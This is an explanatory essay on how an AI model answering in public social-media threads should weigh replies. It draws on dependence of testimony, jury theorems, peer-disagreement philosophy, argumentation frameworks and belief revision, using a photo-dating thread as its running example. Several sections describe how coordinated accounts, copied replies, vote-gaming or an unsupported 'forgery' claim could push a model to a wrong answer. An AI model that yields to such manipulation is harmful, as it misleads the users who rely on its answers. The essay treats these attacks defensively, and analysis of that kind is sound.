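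Some philosophers reject the principle that a wholly dependent opinion adds nothing. In *When experts disagree* (2007), Coady argues that the principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof of it needs an illegitimate assumption. Coady defends a qualified form of going by the numbers. Barnett's *Belief Dependence* sets out another objection, which Jennifer Lackey raised in 2013. A student who copies a neighbour's exam answer after checking it, or after judging that the neighbour is good at logic, adds some support. A student who copies blindly adds none, but Lackey does not count that student as an epistemic peer, meaning someone with equally good evidence who reasons equally well. Lackey concludes that the student's irrationality explains why the copied answer adds nothing, so no principle about dependence is needed.

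Barnett agrees that the careful copier adds support, because nobody could be certain beforehand that the two would agree. To answer the rest of the objection, Barnett imagines millions of people who judge a chicken's sex by the same method, which is 90% reliable and which nobody ever misapplies. All of them are competent and none copied anyone, yet their unanimous verdict deserves a credence of 0.9, the same as one person's. This seems to me a decisive reason to keep some principle of dependence. The same reasoning applies to threads. If five people put a photograph through the same image search and report the top result, their reports amount to one check.

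When two people who are each right five times in six agree on an answer, it deserves a credence of 0.96 if they reached it independently, but only 0.83 if one always copies the other.

People can also stop adding evidence while reasoning well. Economists call this an information cascade, and Coady draws on their work. Suppose nobody starts with a view about the station, everyone checks privately with the 0.6 reliability used above, and the first two people both find and post "this week". The odds are now 9 to 1 for this week over each other date. If a third person's own check pointed to 2019, the odds for 2019 would triple, but this week would still be three times as likely. The third person therefore posts "this week" whatever they found, and so does everyone after them.

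### Telling copies from independent replies

The text of a reply often can't show whether it is a copy. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) proves this for two matching reports, each right with probability 0.7, on a yes-or-no question that starts at even odds. The right credence is 0.70 if one report is a copy and about 0.845 if they are independent. A rule that uses only the reports must give the same credence in both cases, so it will be off by 0.07 or more in at least one of them.

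Similar wording is a poor guide to whether reports share a source. Bara had a language model write reports from fictional company documents, then used software to group reports with similar text. Changing how the reports were written changed the average number of groups by 1.4, while a fourfold change in the number of underlying sources changed it by only 0.04. Models can also treat copies as extra evidence. Some AI judges in *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) moved from "unsure" towards "true" when they saw three copies of one report.

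A better approach is to ask where the evidence came from. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) includes instructions for an AI judge to group sources by "evidence root". Reposts and paraphrases share a root, while separate interviews or measurements have different roots even if they concern the same event. In the station thread, P1, P2 and P3 would probably share one root, and P4 and P5 would each have their own.

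This grouping doesn't have to be certain. Suppose the model starts with even odds that P2 and P3 both copied P1 or both worked independently. Their match with P1 is evidence of copying, because independent replies would often have differed and copies could not. The resulting credence for 2019 is 0.30 before P5's link, much closer to the 0.33 for copies than to the 0.09 for independent replies. The link raises it to 0.96.

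### How many independent replies a crowd is worth

Most replies are only partly independent of one another. If the errors in n replies have an average correlation of r, a common estimate is that they are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent replies. Ten replies correlated at 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8. The estimate cannot exceed 1/r, so at that correlation even a thousand replies count as less than 2. Clemen and Winkler (1985) remarked in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that such upper bounds "tend to be remarkably low".

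Bara shows that the formula is exact for numerical estimates whose errors are normally distributed and all equally correlated. For other kinds of reply, it is an approximation. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gives the exact value for yes-or-no reports that are each right 65% of the time. Three agreeing reports from one source, correlated at 0.3, are worth 1.70 independent reports, while the formula gives 1.88.

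*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges whose errors were correlated at 0.206 were worth 3.51 independent judges. Asking several models to check a public answer may therefore add less evidence than the same number of independent checks would. If the errors of P1, P2 and P3 were correlated at 0.5, their replies would count as 1.5 independent replies, and the probability of 2019 would be roughly 0.27 before counting P5's link.

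### Condorcet's jury theorem

The best-known argument for trusting a majority is a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. If voters answer a yes-or-no question independently, and each has the same probability above one half of being right, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the group grows. When each voter is right with probability 0.6, the majority is right with probability 0.65 in a group of three, 0.75 in a group of 11 and 0.98 in a group of 101. When each voter is right with probability 0.4, the majority becomes less likely to be right as the group grows, and in a group of 101 it is right with probability 0.02.

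If voters are independent and each is right 60% of the time, the strength of the evidence from a vote depends on the margin, not the size of the group. A vote of 3 to 0 multiplies the odds that the majority is right by (0.6/0.4)³, or about 3.4, and so does a vote of 52 to 49. Hundreds of people on each side of a dispute may therefore provide little more evidence than three people who agree.

Correlation between voters limits how accurate the majority can be. Suppose that half the time all 101 voters repeat a single source, which is right with probability 0.6, and otherwise they vote independently. Each voter is still right 60% of the time, but the majority is now right only 79% of the time, and adding voters cannot raise that above 80%. Bara describes a related result from Dietrich and List (2004), in which even the most competent jury can reach the wrong verdict if all its jurors rely on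 the same misleading evidence. The same pattern appears in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), where all nine AI judges were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number of such items would have been less than one.

### Who bothers to object

The calculations so far ignore the people who read the answer and say nothing. Suppose 10,000 people read it, and each objects with probability 0.001 if it is right and 0.002 if it is wrong. Even if the answer is right, the chance that nobody objects is less than 1 in 20,000, so an objection from someone is almost no evidence that the answer is wrong.

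The number of objections is evidence, because a right answer would draw about 10 and a wrong one about 20. For k objections, the likelihood ratio in favour of the answer is (0.001/0.002)^k × (0.999/0.998)^(10,000 − k). Ten objections favour the answer by about 22 to 1, and twenty count against it by about 48 to 1. The evidence starts to count against the answer at 15 objections.

A model can't interpret the number of objections unless it knows how many people saw its answer. With 5,000 readers instead of 10,000, the same ten objections would count against the answer by about 7 to 1. Not knowing the number of readers matters less in small threads. Many of Grok's replies get 20 views or fewer, and at these rates one objection from 20 readers counts against the answer by about 2 to 1. The calculation also assumes that readers decide separately whether to object, but in a pile-on, most of the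 objectors may be following the first few.

Selection also changes what contradictory corrections mean. Suppose everyone who thinks the photograph is from 2019 stays silent, and the model doesn't know how many such people there are. It can learn only from how the objectors divide. If 2019 is right, their errors split evenly between the two other dates. If this week is right, three quarters of the objectors should say "this week". P1 and P4 split evenly, which fits 2019 slightly better, so the model's credence in 2019 rises from 0.60 to 0.67 instead of falling to 0.33. A model can therefore sometimes treat disagreement among its critics as support for its answer, but only if it has reason to think that people who agree with it are staying silent.

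An objection should also count for less if the model expected it. Mulligan's *The Epistemology of Disagreement* adopts this formula: new credence = old credence + λ × (reported credence − expected credence), where λ measures how much independent insight the other person offers. In Mulligan's example, a gambler gives a horse a 0.8 chance of winning. A colleague who uses the same method also says 0.8, as the gambler expected, so the gambler's credence stays the same. Another colleague uses a different method, and the gambler expects them to say 0.4. They say 0.8 too, and with λ at 0.3, the gambler's credence rises to 0.92. By the same reasoning, a user who disputes everything a model posts gives it little new evidence by disputing one more answer.

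This problem affects P5's link less. Users who want the answer to be 2019 may search harder for support, but they are unlikely to find a genuine 2019 page showing a photograph taken this week, however many of them search.

### Accounts that act together

Computer scientists call it a Sybil attack when one person poses as several. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) cites John Douceur's proof that preventing such attacks requires either a central authority to vouch for identities or unrealistic assumptions. Distrusting new accounts helps but also penalises honest newcomers, such as a witness who joins to say what they saw.

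Even a small chance of coordination makes unanimous replies much weaker evidence. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one campaign wrote every reply and would have said "this week" whatever the truth. Three unanimous replies then favour this week over 2019 by about 12 to 1, compared with 27 to 1 if they were certainly independent. Ten favour it by only 1.6 to 1, because ten honest people who are each right 60% of the time would all give the true date in only 0.6% of cases, so their agreement is more likely to come from a campaign than from independent replies.

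The organizers of a campaign who knew this could include a few dissenters and vary the wording. The model is safer relying on material that it can check for itself and that would be hard to produce if the claim were false. A page held by an independent archive meets that standard better than a screenshot of the same page.

### When the model doesn't know the rates

One objection is that a model in a real thread rarely has information on how reliable the repliers are, how correlated their errors are or how many people stayed silent. Made-up figures could make a guess look like a calculation.

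The best counterargument is that the model makes assumptions about these rates even if it doesn't state them. Siding with the majority assumes that the replies are roughly independent and more accurate than chance, while ignoring them assumes that their likelihood ratio is 1. If the model states the rates, it can at least vary them over a plausible range and see whether its answer changes. In the station thread, 2019 remains the best answer for every combination in the tables as long as the model can open the archived page. If it can't, the answer depends on whether P2 and P3 copied, and the model should say that the date is uncertain.

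The strongest models can now do the arithmetic. Shao and colleagues gave four models 2,976 problems, each with six reports from two sources, and told them how reliable and how correlated the reports were. For three agreeing reports with an exact worth of 1.70, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave that weight, while Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 2.64 and GPT-6 Luna gave 0.67. So smaller models may need help with the calculation even when they know how reliable and correlated the reports are, while larger models have difficulty finding that out.

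Giving models a simple rule can make their answers worse. When Shao and colleagues told the models to count each source only once, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so, and their typical error on independent reports rose from almost zero to about 0.2. The same instruction made Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent and more accurate when they were copies.

A platform could estimate some of the rates from its own records, by checking how often objections with a working link, a first-hand claim or no reason turned out to be right. It would have to keep updating these estimates, because people who wanted to mislead the model would imitate whichever kind of objection had the best record.

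## The restaurant bill example and how far to defer to people who disagree

Two people can study the same evidence and still reach different answers. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, gives the best-known example. Five friends agree to split a dinner bill evenly after adding a 20% tip. One works out each person's share in their head and gets $43, and another gets $45. Both can see the bill. They have done this many times before, and when they disagreed, each was right as often as the other. Neither is unusually tired, has drunk more than the other, or feels more or less sure than usual.

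Christensen thinks the first diner should now be about as confident in $45 as in $43. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) points out, the diners should split the difference between their credences, not between the amounts, so this doesn't mean settling on $44.

### What the other answer is evidence of

The friend's answer shows that at least one of the two has made a mistake, though it adds no information about the bill itself. Philosophers call such an answer higher-order evidence, meaning evidence about how well someone has handled the evidence they already had.

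Such evidence can also come from sources other than disagreement. Christensen imagines a doctor who calculates a dose and then learns that they had earlier taken a drug that makes 99% of people get such calculations wrong. The doctor should ask someone to check the dose, even if they are in the unaffected 1%, because they can't tell whether they are.

Suppose that each diner is right 90% of the time, that their mistakes are independent, and that two wrong sums never match. They then disagree 19% of the time. In 9% of all cases only the first diner is right, in 9% only the friend is, and in 1% neither is. If the first diner gets $43 and the friend gets $45, the first diner's credence in $43 should therefore fall from 0.90 to 0.09/0.19, or about 0.47, and their credence in $45 should rise to the same value.

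Some replies in a thread are more like the friend's answer than others. If P1 in the flooded station thread dated the photograph by looking at it, P1's reply is mainly evidence about whether the model misread the picture, while P5's link is new evidence about the date.

### Setting the disputed sum aside

Under Christensen's independence principle, the first diner has to judge who is more likely to be wrong without relying on the disputed calculation. They can't reason that the share is $43, so the friend must have made a mistake. They may take into account that the friend has been drinking, for instance.

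Christensen supports the principle with the example of two equally good weather forecasters who study the same data. One puts the chance of rain at 55% and the other at 45%. Before they started, each should have said that if they disagreed, they were equally likely to be wrong. They already knew that each would find their own reasoning convincing, so finding it convincing now is no reason to change that estimate. The same applies to a diner who has worked out a share of the bill.

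Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defends the equal weight view, on which you should give an epistemic peer's conclusion the same weight as your own. More precisely, the probability you assign to being right should be the one you would have assigned before thinking the question through, had you known the circumstances of the disagreement. If you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, a disagreement on a hot day should move you less.

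In Elga's main argument, two friends judge a long series of horse races and never learn the results. If one of them could reasonably be 70% confident of being right whenever they disagreed, then after 100 disagreements that friend would expect to have been right about 70 times, and would conclude that they were the better judge. Elga calls this absurd, because the friend would have learned it only by comparing the other person's verdicts with their own.

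### An answer of $450

If the friend had said $450, the first diner could dismiss the answer. The obvious reason is that a share can't exceed the total, and at $43 each the whole table owes only $215. But that reason seems to be part of the reasoning that the independence principle sets aside.

Christensen replies that comparing a share with the total is a much more reliable method than mental arithmetic, and that the friend has probably not used it. The diner would have rejected the friend's $450 on the same grounds if it had been their own result. Elga adds that even before doing the sum, the diner would have expected any answer from the friend that looked insane to be wrong. If the friend finds the diner's $43 just as insane, and each has been right in about half of such disagreements, the two are again equally likely to be right.

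Being very confident does not by itself justify dismissing someone who disagrees. In another of Christensen's examples, each ticket in a million-ticket lottery carries three numbers whose sum is its entry number. You add up the numbers on a friend's ticket and find that it lost, which was almost certain before you checked. Your friend then adds them up and says it won. You should now be much less confident that it lost, because you both relied on the same kind of addition. A model that assigns a high probability to its answer should likewise take it seriously when a user has done the same calculation and got a different result.

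### Whether it matters who is right

Kelly (2010), in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, objects that the equal weight view makes the original evidence irrelevant once people have reacted to it. Suppose two people share evidence that supports a credence of only 0.3 in some claim. Both misjudge it, one arriving at 0.7 and the other at 0.9. If they split the difference, they settle on 0.8, and it is hard to see how comparing two bad judgments could make that credence reasonable.

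Defenders of equal weight can answer that someone may respond well to new information and still end up with an unreasonable belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man who hears a bump at night and irrationally concludes that there is an intruder. When he finds nobody upstairs, he is right to infer that the intruder is downstairs, given what he already believes, but his new belief is still unreasonable. Kelly considers this kind of reply and objects that two people could then end up with the same evidence and the same credence, yet one would be reasonable and the other would not.

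On Kelly's total evidence view, a reasonable credence depends on both the original evidence and what other people concluded from it. If the bill comes to $43, the diner who got $43 should lose some confidence but can still favour that figure. Kelly agrees that being right doesn't entitle anyone to ignore others. In one example, a mathematician finds a sound proof, but every colleague who examines it independently declares it unsound. The mathematician should become less sure of the proof, because they can't be certain that the colleagues are wrong.

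A diner who has added wrongly will also think that the bill supports their figure, which is a problem for this view. Kelly replies that someone who correctly recognises what the evidence supports has a better justification than someone who only seems to, even if both feel equally sure. This may be right about the two diners, but neither can use it to decide what to do. A model needs a rule it can follow without first establishing whether the mistake is its own, and here the equal weight view gives more usable advice.

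### Confidence and self-knowledge

Lackey (2008) argues in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance* that the effect of a disagreement depends on how much justified confidence you had and on what you know about your own situation. Besong explains in *Disagreeing with Confidence* how this knowledge of your own situation could break a tie. You may know that you are not exhausted, depressed or affected by medication, but not know the same about the other person. If you have eaten at a restaurant for 15 years and a friend denies that it is where you say, something is more likely to be wrong with your friend than with you.

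Besong argues that this view can excuse dogmatism. In one example, Keith sees a man steal a library book and recognises him as Tom, a student he knows well. He calls out Tom's name, and the man runs. Keith's colleague Terence then says that Tom had told him he would be at a conference thousands of miles away, and that Tom has an identical twin. Keith had good reason to be very confident, and he knows more about his own state of mind, including that he is sober and well rested, than about Terence's. On a strict reading of Lackey, he needn't change his view. But he clearly should be less sure, because Terence has given him evidence that his knowledge of his own state of mind doesn't justify ignoring.

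A model is also less able to use Lackey's tie-breaker, because it can't rule out a fault in its training by examining itself the way a diner can rule out having drunk too much wine. It may still have a record that it ran a calculation or opened a page, which would be a better reason to keep its answer than having stated high confidence.

### Ten other diners

Suppose ten other people at a larger table all get $45. All ten must have made a mistake if $43 is right, but only the first diner has if $45 is right. If each person is right 90% of the time and works independently, the odds favour $45 by at least 9⁹ to 1, or about 387 million to 1. Even a 1% chance that all ten are repeating one person's answer could cut the odds to about 39 to 1, but the first diner should still switch.

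Averaging credences would understate the case for switching. If everyone has a credence of 0.9 in their own figure, and the first diner has 0.01 in $45, the average for $45 is 0.82. The first diner would be less confident in $45 than any of the other ten was, even though ten separate calculations are better evidence than one. Elga says that equal weight does not in general mean averaging, and Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What is the “Equal Weight View”?*, discuss how hard it is to state the view precisely in terms of probability.

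The order in which people take in opinions and other evidence can also matter. *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity* (2009) identifies this as a problem for Elga's framework, and it can arise with simple averaging. If a model gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and a user gives it 0.5, they average 0.70, and evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 then raises this to 0.875. If each takes in the evidence first, they reach 0.96 and 0.75, which average 0.86. The difference is small here, but a model's answer shouldn't depend on whether it sees the evidence before or after the objection.

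Now suppose that all ten reject $43, but five get $45 and the other five get $41. If all the sums were independent, $45 and $41 would each be at least 6,561 times as likely as $43. However, five people rarely make the same slip by chance. The groups more likely did different sums, for example because one left tax out when working out the tip. If each group's figure counts as one calculation that is right 90% of the time, each of the three figures has a probability of about 0.32. The first diner would learn more by asking what each group included than by counting how many people got each figure.

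The table shows that the views differ most when there is only one dissenter. It covers a case where the ten worked separately and the bill really comes to $43. The true total matters only for Kelly's view.

| Other answers | Equal weight view | Kelly's total evidence view | Lackey's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| One friend gets $45 | Be equally confident in both figures | Lose confidence in $43 but still favour it | Give ground, unless the sum justifies very high confidence |
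| One friend gets $450 | Keep $43 | Keep $43 | Keep $43 |
| Ten get $45 | Switch to $45 | Probably switch to $45 | Switch to $45 |
| Five get $45 and five get $41 | Doubt $43 and leave the other two level | Do the same, but keep more credence in $43 | Doubt $43 and leave the other two level |

Kelly's view comes close to the equal weight view in large groups because the opinions of enough independent peers can outweigh the original evidence. Lackey (2010), in *What should we do when we disagree?*, likewise objects that firmer views can't explain why many independent dissenters should eventually change someone's mind. Knowing that you are sober is a much better reason to think that one friend made a mistake than to think that ten did.

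### Spinelessness and self-defeat

Capable people disagree about most questions in politics and philosophy, so the equal weight view might seem to require suspending judgment on all of them. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness, and replies that opponents on such questions rarely count each other as peers. Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but they also disagree about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she still thinks Beth is wrong about these related questions, so she doesn't expect Beth to be as reliable as she is about abortion.

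One worry is that Ann will end up listening only to people who already agree with her. Elga answers that Ann should still hear opposing arguments with an open mind, and that people who differ only a little on related questions should often shift each other's views a good deal. Another objection is that Ann should treat all the related questions as one large dispute and not assume that her own side is right. Elga replies that if she set aside her views on all of them, she would have no definite opinion about Beth's reliability, so the equal weight view would not tell her what to do. Judging critics by their views on related questions is risky for a public model, because if its errors on a subject are connected, it could use each one to discount the people who correct the others. Christensen accepts more of the supposedly spineless conclusion than Elga does. He thinks disagreement is common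 where evidence is thin or people handle it badly, and that people should be less confident there.

The equal weight view also faces the objection that it defeats itself. Weatherson notes that able philosophers reject it. Anyone who follows the view should therefore, apparently, become less confident in it. In *How to disagree about how to disagree*, Elga (2010) accepts that views which always require moving toward the other side's opinion can offer incoherent advice when the dispute is about disagreement itself, so he exempts that subject. Christensen instead applies his view to his own paper, and says that he should be less confident in it if half of his peers remain unconvinced after reading it carefully.

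Something like Elga's exemption has a practical justification in a public thread, even if it can look like special pleading. If users could vote on how the model weighs their replies, a group that wanted the wrong date could first get the model to follow the majority, then outvote everyone else on the date.

### A model among strangers

These arguments don't require both parties to be human. Kelly points out that an opinion, like the colour of litmus paper, is evidence because it tends to vary with the facts. He imagines a machine that predicts rain as accurately as its builder and argues that it would be odd to treat its reading differently from an equally accurate person's opinion.

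The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests treating someone much like a peer if you can't tell whether they are more or less reliable than you, just as you would treat two people alike if you couldn't tell which was heavier. Most people in a thread are unknown to a model in this way. But if the model has some idea of how often it and the public get a kind of question right, treating them as peers defers to them too much. The next table keeps the earlier assumptions, with a model that is right 90% of the time, and varies the accuracy of one person who disagrees.

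| How often the other person is right | Credence in the model's answer | Credence in theirs | Credence that both are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.31 | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

If the model thinks a stranger is equally likely to be right 90% or 10% of the time, the 50% row applies. Disagreement from one such stranger should make the model slightly less confident, but not change its answer.

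Reliability also varies by subject. Elga notes that you might count someone as a peer in arithmetic but not in disputes about euthanasia. A model may know better than most people when a railway line opened, but a passenger on the platform may know better than the model whether the station is flooded now. A single trust score for each user would not reflect these differences.

A model can often redo the sum, but it may make the same mistake if it follows the same steps. Suppose it gets its first answer again 95% of the time if that answer was right and 50% of the time if it was wrong. Getting $43 a second time then favours $43 by only 1.9 to 1, which would raise a 50% chance that $43 is right to about 66%. Using a calculator would give much stronger evidence, as long as the model had read the bill correctly. The model could also show its working, so that the person who got $45 could find the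 step where they differ.

P4's claim to have been at the station in 2021 is harder to check because the model has no access to P4's memory. It has to decide how far to trust P4, or ask for something it can examine, such as another photograph from that day.

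## The same thread analysed as a graph of arguments

The analysis so far weights each reply in the flooded station thread by its author's likely reliability. Argumentation theorists often ignore who wrote each reply and ask which claims survive the objections to them. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) introduced the standard method. It uses an argumentation framework, which is a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which others. The framework can be drawn as a graph, with a dot for each argument and an arrow for each attack. An argument's content affects the result only by determining which arguments it attacks and which attack it.

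### Which arguments survive

A set of arguments defends an argument if the set attacks every argument that attacks it. The set is admissible if it defends all its members and contains no attacks between them. A preferred extension is an admissible set that no larger admissible set contains. To find the grounded extension, start with the arguments that nothing attacks, add every argument that this set defends, and repeat until nothing is left to add. Each preferred extension is a position that someone could consistently hold, whereas the grounded extension contains only the arguments a sceptic would accept.

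In the station thread, "2019", "2021" and "this week" exclude one another, so each attacks the other two. No argument is free from attack, so the grounded extension is empty. Each date by itself is a preferred extension, because it attacks both of its attackers. Dung's example of such a tie is Richard Nixon, who was presumably a pacifist because he was a Quaker, and presumably not a pacifist because he was a Republican.

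P5's archived page shows that the photograph existed by 2019, so it attacks both "2021" and "this week". Nothing attacks the page, so it enters the grounded extension first. It defends "2019" against both rivals, so "2019" enters next. These two arguments now also form the only preferred extension. Bayes' rule favoured the same date, but it also gave a probability, which the graph does not.

Repeating a claim doesn't change the result. Suppose software enters the replies from P1, P2 and P3 as three separate arguments for this week. The grounded extension is still empty before P5 replies, and the page attacks all three arguments afterwards. The same would be true of a thousand copies, so a campaign gains nothing by adding accounts that repeat one claim.

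One new objection can change the result, though. Suppose someone replies to P5 that the page is a forgery and gives no reason. If the software enters this as an attack on the page, nothing attacks the forgery claim, so it enters the grounded extension, the page drops out, and the three dates are tied again. Dung set out to formalise the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best", and in a thread anyone can have the last word. To prevent this, the model needs rules about how people must back up a claim.

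### What a challenge obliges someone to do

Douglas Walton and Erik Krabbe proposed such rules in *Commitment in Dialogue* (1995). The rules track each speaker's commitments and separate assertions from concessions, which a speaker grants only for the sake of the discussion. When someone challenges an assertion, the speaker must give an argument for it or withdraw it, but a speaker doesn't have to defend a concession. When someone points out that two of a speaker's commitments contradict each other, the speaker must give up at least one.

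Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst developed a similar set of rules, called pragma-dialectics, for people who want to resolve a disagreement on its merits. Anyone who puts forward a standpoint must defend it if asked and withdraw it if the defence fails. If the defence succeeds, the other side must withdraw its doubt. But treating a failed defence as proof of the opposite standpoint is a fallacy under these rules.

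A bare "Are you sure?" therefore obliges a model to give its reasons but not to change its answer, and it doesn't support any other answer. If the model can't state a reason for 2019, it should withdraw the claim and call the date uncertain until P5 replies. P1 expressed doubt but also took a standpoint, "this week", which the model can ask P1 to defend. The person who called the page a forgery also has to defend that claim, and the model can leave it out of the graph until they give a reason.

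These rules would work badly if a model had to start again for each new challenger, because a challenge takes almost no effort to post. In pragma-dialectics, nobody has to defend a standpoint twice against the same opponent from the same starting points. A thread has many opponents, but they can all read the same defence. If ten people ask for a source, the model can give it once and refer the others to that post, unless one of them raises a new point.

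The participants in a thread have not agreed to these rules, and no referee makes P1 withdraw an unsupported claim. A model can still follow the rules itself, but it will then sometimes withdraw an answer while other participants never defend theirs.

### Disputes with more than two sides

Most dialogue rules assume two parties, one for a claim and one against it. Lewiński (2013), in *Polylogical fallacies*, uses the term "polylogue" for an argument between three or more parties with distinct positions. A party consists of everyone who argues for the same position, so P1, P2 and P3 form one party, however many accounts they have.

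The number of positions partly depends on the question. "When was this taken?" allows many positions, but "Is this from 2019?" allows only yes and no. Users who tag Grok with "is this true?" are also asking a yes-or-no question, even if the people in the thread hold several views.

Lewiński gives an example of three people choosing between flights that all cost €800. The first suggests one that takes 16 hours, and the second objects that another takes 14. If only two people were talking, that would settle the choice. But the third has found a flight that takes 12 hours, so the second person's own standard now counts against their choice. An objection can therefore defeat one rival position without establishing the objector's own.

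Analysts usually reduce such disputes to two sides, according to *Argumentative Polylogues in a Dialectical Framework* (Lewiński and Aakhus, 2014). They either sort everyone into two main camps or split the dispute into many separate two-party encounters. Aakhus and Lewiński (2017) add that analysts often notice the many parties in a real controversy but then return to two-party models.

Both reductions would mislead a model in the station thread. If it sorts people into supporters and critics of its answer, it groups P4 with P1, P2 and P3, and the four seem to agree when they don't. A good argument against 2019 would then look like an argument for this week, although it leaves 2021 just as open. This is a false dilemma, which Lewiński analyses as a fallacy of polylogues.

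If the model instead answers each person separately, it may give in to P1 and then to P4, and commit itself to two incompatible dates. A chatbot that receives only one branch of a thread has to answer this way, whether or not its developers intended it. It could also make the subtler mistake of relying on an argument that answers only P1. If it tells P1 that the photograph was already online last year, this defeats "this week" but gives no reason to prefer 2019 to 2021, as P4 could rightly point out.

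### Why the latest reply should not win

Logicians have a separate theory of how to change beliefs, called AGM after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. It represents beliefs as a set of sentences that contains everything that follows from them. To revise the set by a new sentence, one removes enough that the new sentence no longer contradicts what remains, then adds it. The result should be consistent and should lose no more than necessary. One of the theory's postulates, Success, requires that the revised set always contain the new sentence.

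The success postulate makes the theory unsuitable for a thread with conflicting replies. A model that follows it must drop 2019 when P1 says "this week", then drop "this week" when P4 says 2021. If P4 had posted first, the model would have ended with "this week". One more unsupported "this week" after P5's link would override the evidence from the archived page. Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl's extension of AGM to repeated revisions explicitly requires that, if a later input contradicts an earlier one, the result must be the same as if the earlier one had never arrived.

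Entering the replies all at once doesn't help either. A photograph has only one date, so "this week and 2021" is a contradiction. AGM would still require the model to accept it, which would commit the model to every sentence in the language, because everything follows from a contradiction.

AGM was meant for a different situation. It assumes that new information is more reliable than old beliefs, as Konieczny explains in *Dynamics of Beliefs*. Konieczny also reports an argument by Delgrande, Dubois and Lang that when successive inputs concern an unchanging world, there is no reason to prefer the latest. That argument applies to the date of a photograph, which doesn't change. But a model has good reason to prefer a newer report on whether the station is flooded now, because the answer can change.

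Non-prioritised revision drops the requirement that every input be accepted. Sven Ove Hansson, who helped develop it, describes several versions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006). Semi-revision adds the new sentence, then restores consistency by giving up either that sentence or some older beliefs, whichever have less epistemic value. Screened revision protects a core of beliefs and rejects any input that contradicts them. Credibility-limited revision accepts only inputs from a set of credible sentences. Selective revision can accept part of an input, so a model could accept that P4 was at the station in 2021 without accepting that the photograph dates from then.

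Selective revision seems the most useful of these for a public thread, because replies often mix plausible claims with doubtful ones. But all of these methods need a prior judgment about which sentences are credible or worth keeping, and the logic doesn't provide one. A model that protected its first answer as a core belief would follow the rules of screened revision but could never learn from P5.

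### Merging the replies

Belief merging treats all sources alike and selects the outcome closest to their beliefs taken together. *Logic Based Merging* (Konieczny and Pino Pérez, 2011) distinguishes majority operators, which are designed to satisfy the group as a whole, from arbitration operators, which are designed to leave no member too dissatisfied.

In their example, four flat owners meet to decide whether to build a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. Building two or more of these will raise the rent. Two owners want all three and don't mind the rent. One wants nothing built and no increase. The fourth wants the tennis court and the car park, also without an increase. The distance between an outcome and an owner is the number of points, out of four (the three facilities and the rent), that would have to change to satisfy that owner. A majority operator minimises the total distance.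 It chooses to build everything and raise the rent, with distances of 0, 0, 4 and 1, a total of 5. An arbitration operator first minimises the largest distance, then the next largest, and so on. It chooses to build only the tennis court or only the car park, with distances of 2, 2, 1 and 1.

Arbitration makes sense for a dispute about what to build, but it can give an absurd answer about a fact. If "this week" is in 2026, three of the five replies that favour a date support 2026, one supports 2021 and one supports 2019. With distance measured in years, the majority operator chooses 2026. If any year is allowed, the arbitration operator chooses 2023, which is at most four years from every reply but which nobody proposed. Konieczny and Pino Pérez note that some operators choose only among the sources' own proposals. They compare this with doctors who recommend different treatments, where picking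 one is better than blending them. With that restriction, arbitration chooses 2021, but only because it lies between the other two dates.

If the model instead treats all wrong dates as equally wrong, both operators choose "this week", because three of the five replies favour it. By definition, a majority operator lets any subgroup prevail if its view is repeated often enough. P2 and P3 can therefore win the dispute by copying P1, a weakness that Dung's framework avoids. Konieczny and Pino Pérez assume that the sources are equally reliable, which is not true of a bare claim and an archived page. Prioritised merging, which Konieczny also describes, gives items different weights, and an item with a high enough weight can outweigh any number of lighter ones. The model would then need a reason for each weight.

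### Language models that build argument graphs

People rarely post their arguments as graphs, so a person or a program has to build them. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024) had language models do this in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*. For each claim, a model writes one argument for and one against, and may add arguments for and against each of those. It then gives every argument a strength from 0 to 1. A fixed formula combines the strengths into a final score, and the claim counts as true if its score is above 0.5.

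The formula combines the strengths of several attackers as 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…, where each v is one attacker's strength, and does the same for supporters. If the combined attack is stronger, the claim's starting score falls by the difference times that score. If the combined support is stronger, the score rises by the difference times its distance from 1.

Repeated arguments become a problem again when arguments have numerical strengths. Suppose "2019" starts at 0.6 and P1's claim attacks it with strength 0.3. The score falls to 0.42. If the model also enters P2 and P3 as attackers of the same strength, the score falls to 0.21 instead. P5's page, as a supporter with strength 0.95, would raise the score to 0.86 with one attacker, but only to 0.72 with three. So the model has to merge repeated arguments before it applies the formula.

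Freedman and colleagues tested the method on 500 general, 500 strategic and 500 medical claims, and found it about as accurate as asking a model to reason step by step. GPT-4o mini judged 81% of claims based on common misconceptions correctly, against 79% with step-by-step reasoning. GPT-4o judged at most 83% of the medical claims correctly, against 85%. When every claim started from a neutral score of 0.5 instead of the model's own estimate, GPT-4o's best result on the medical claims fell to 76%. Much of the accuracy seems to come from the model's first opinion rather than the graph.

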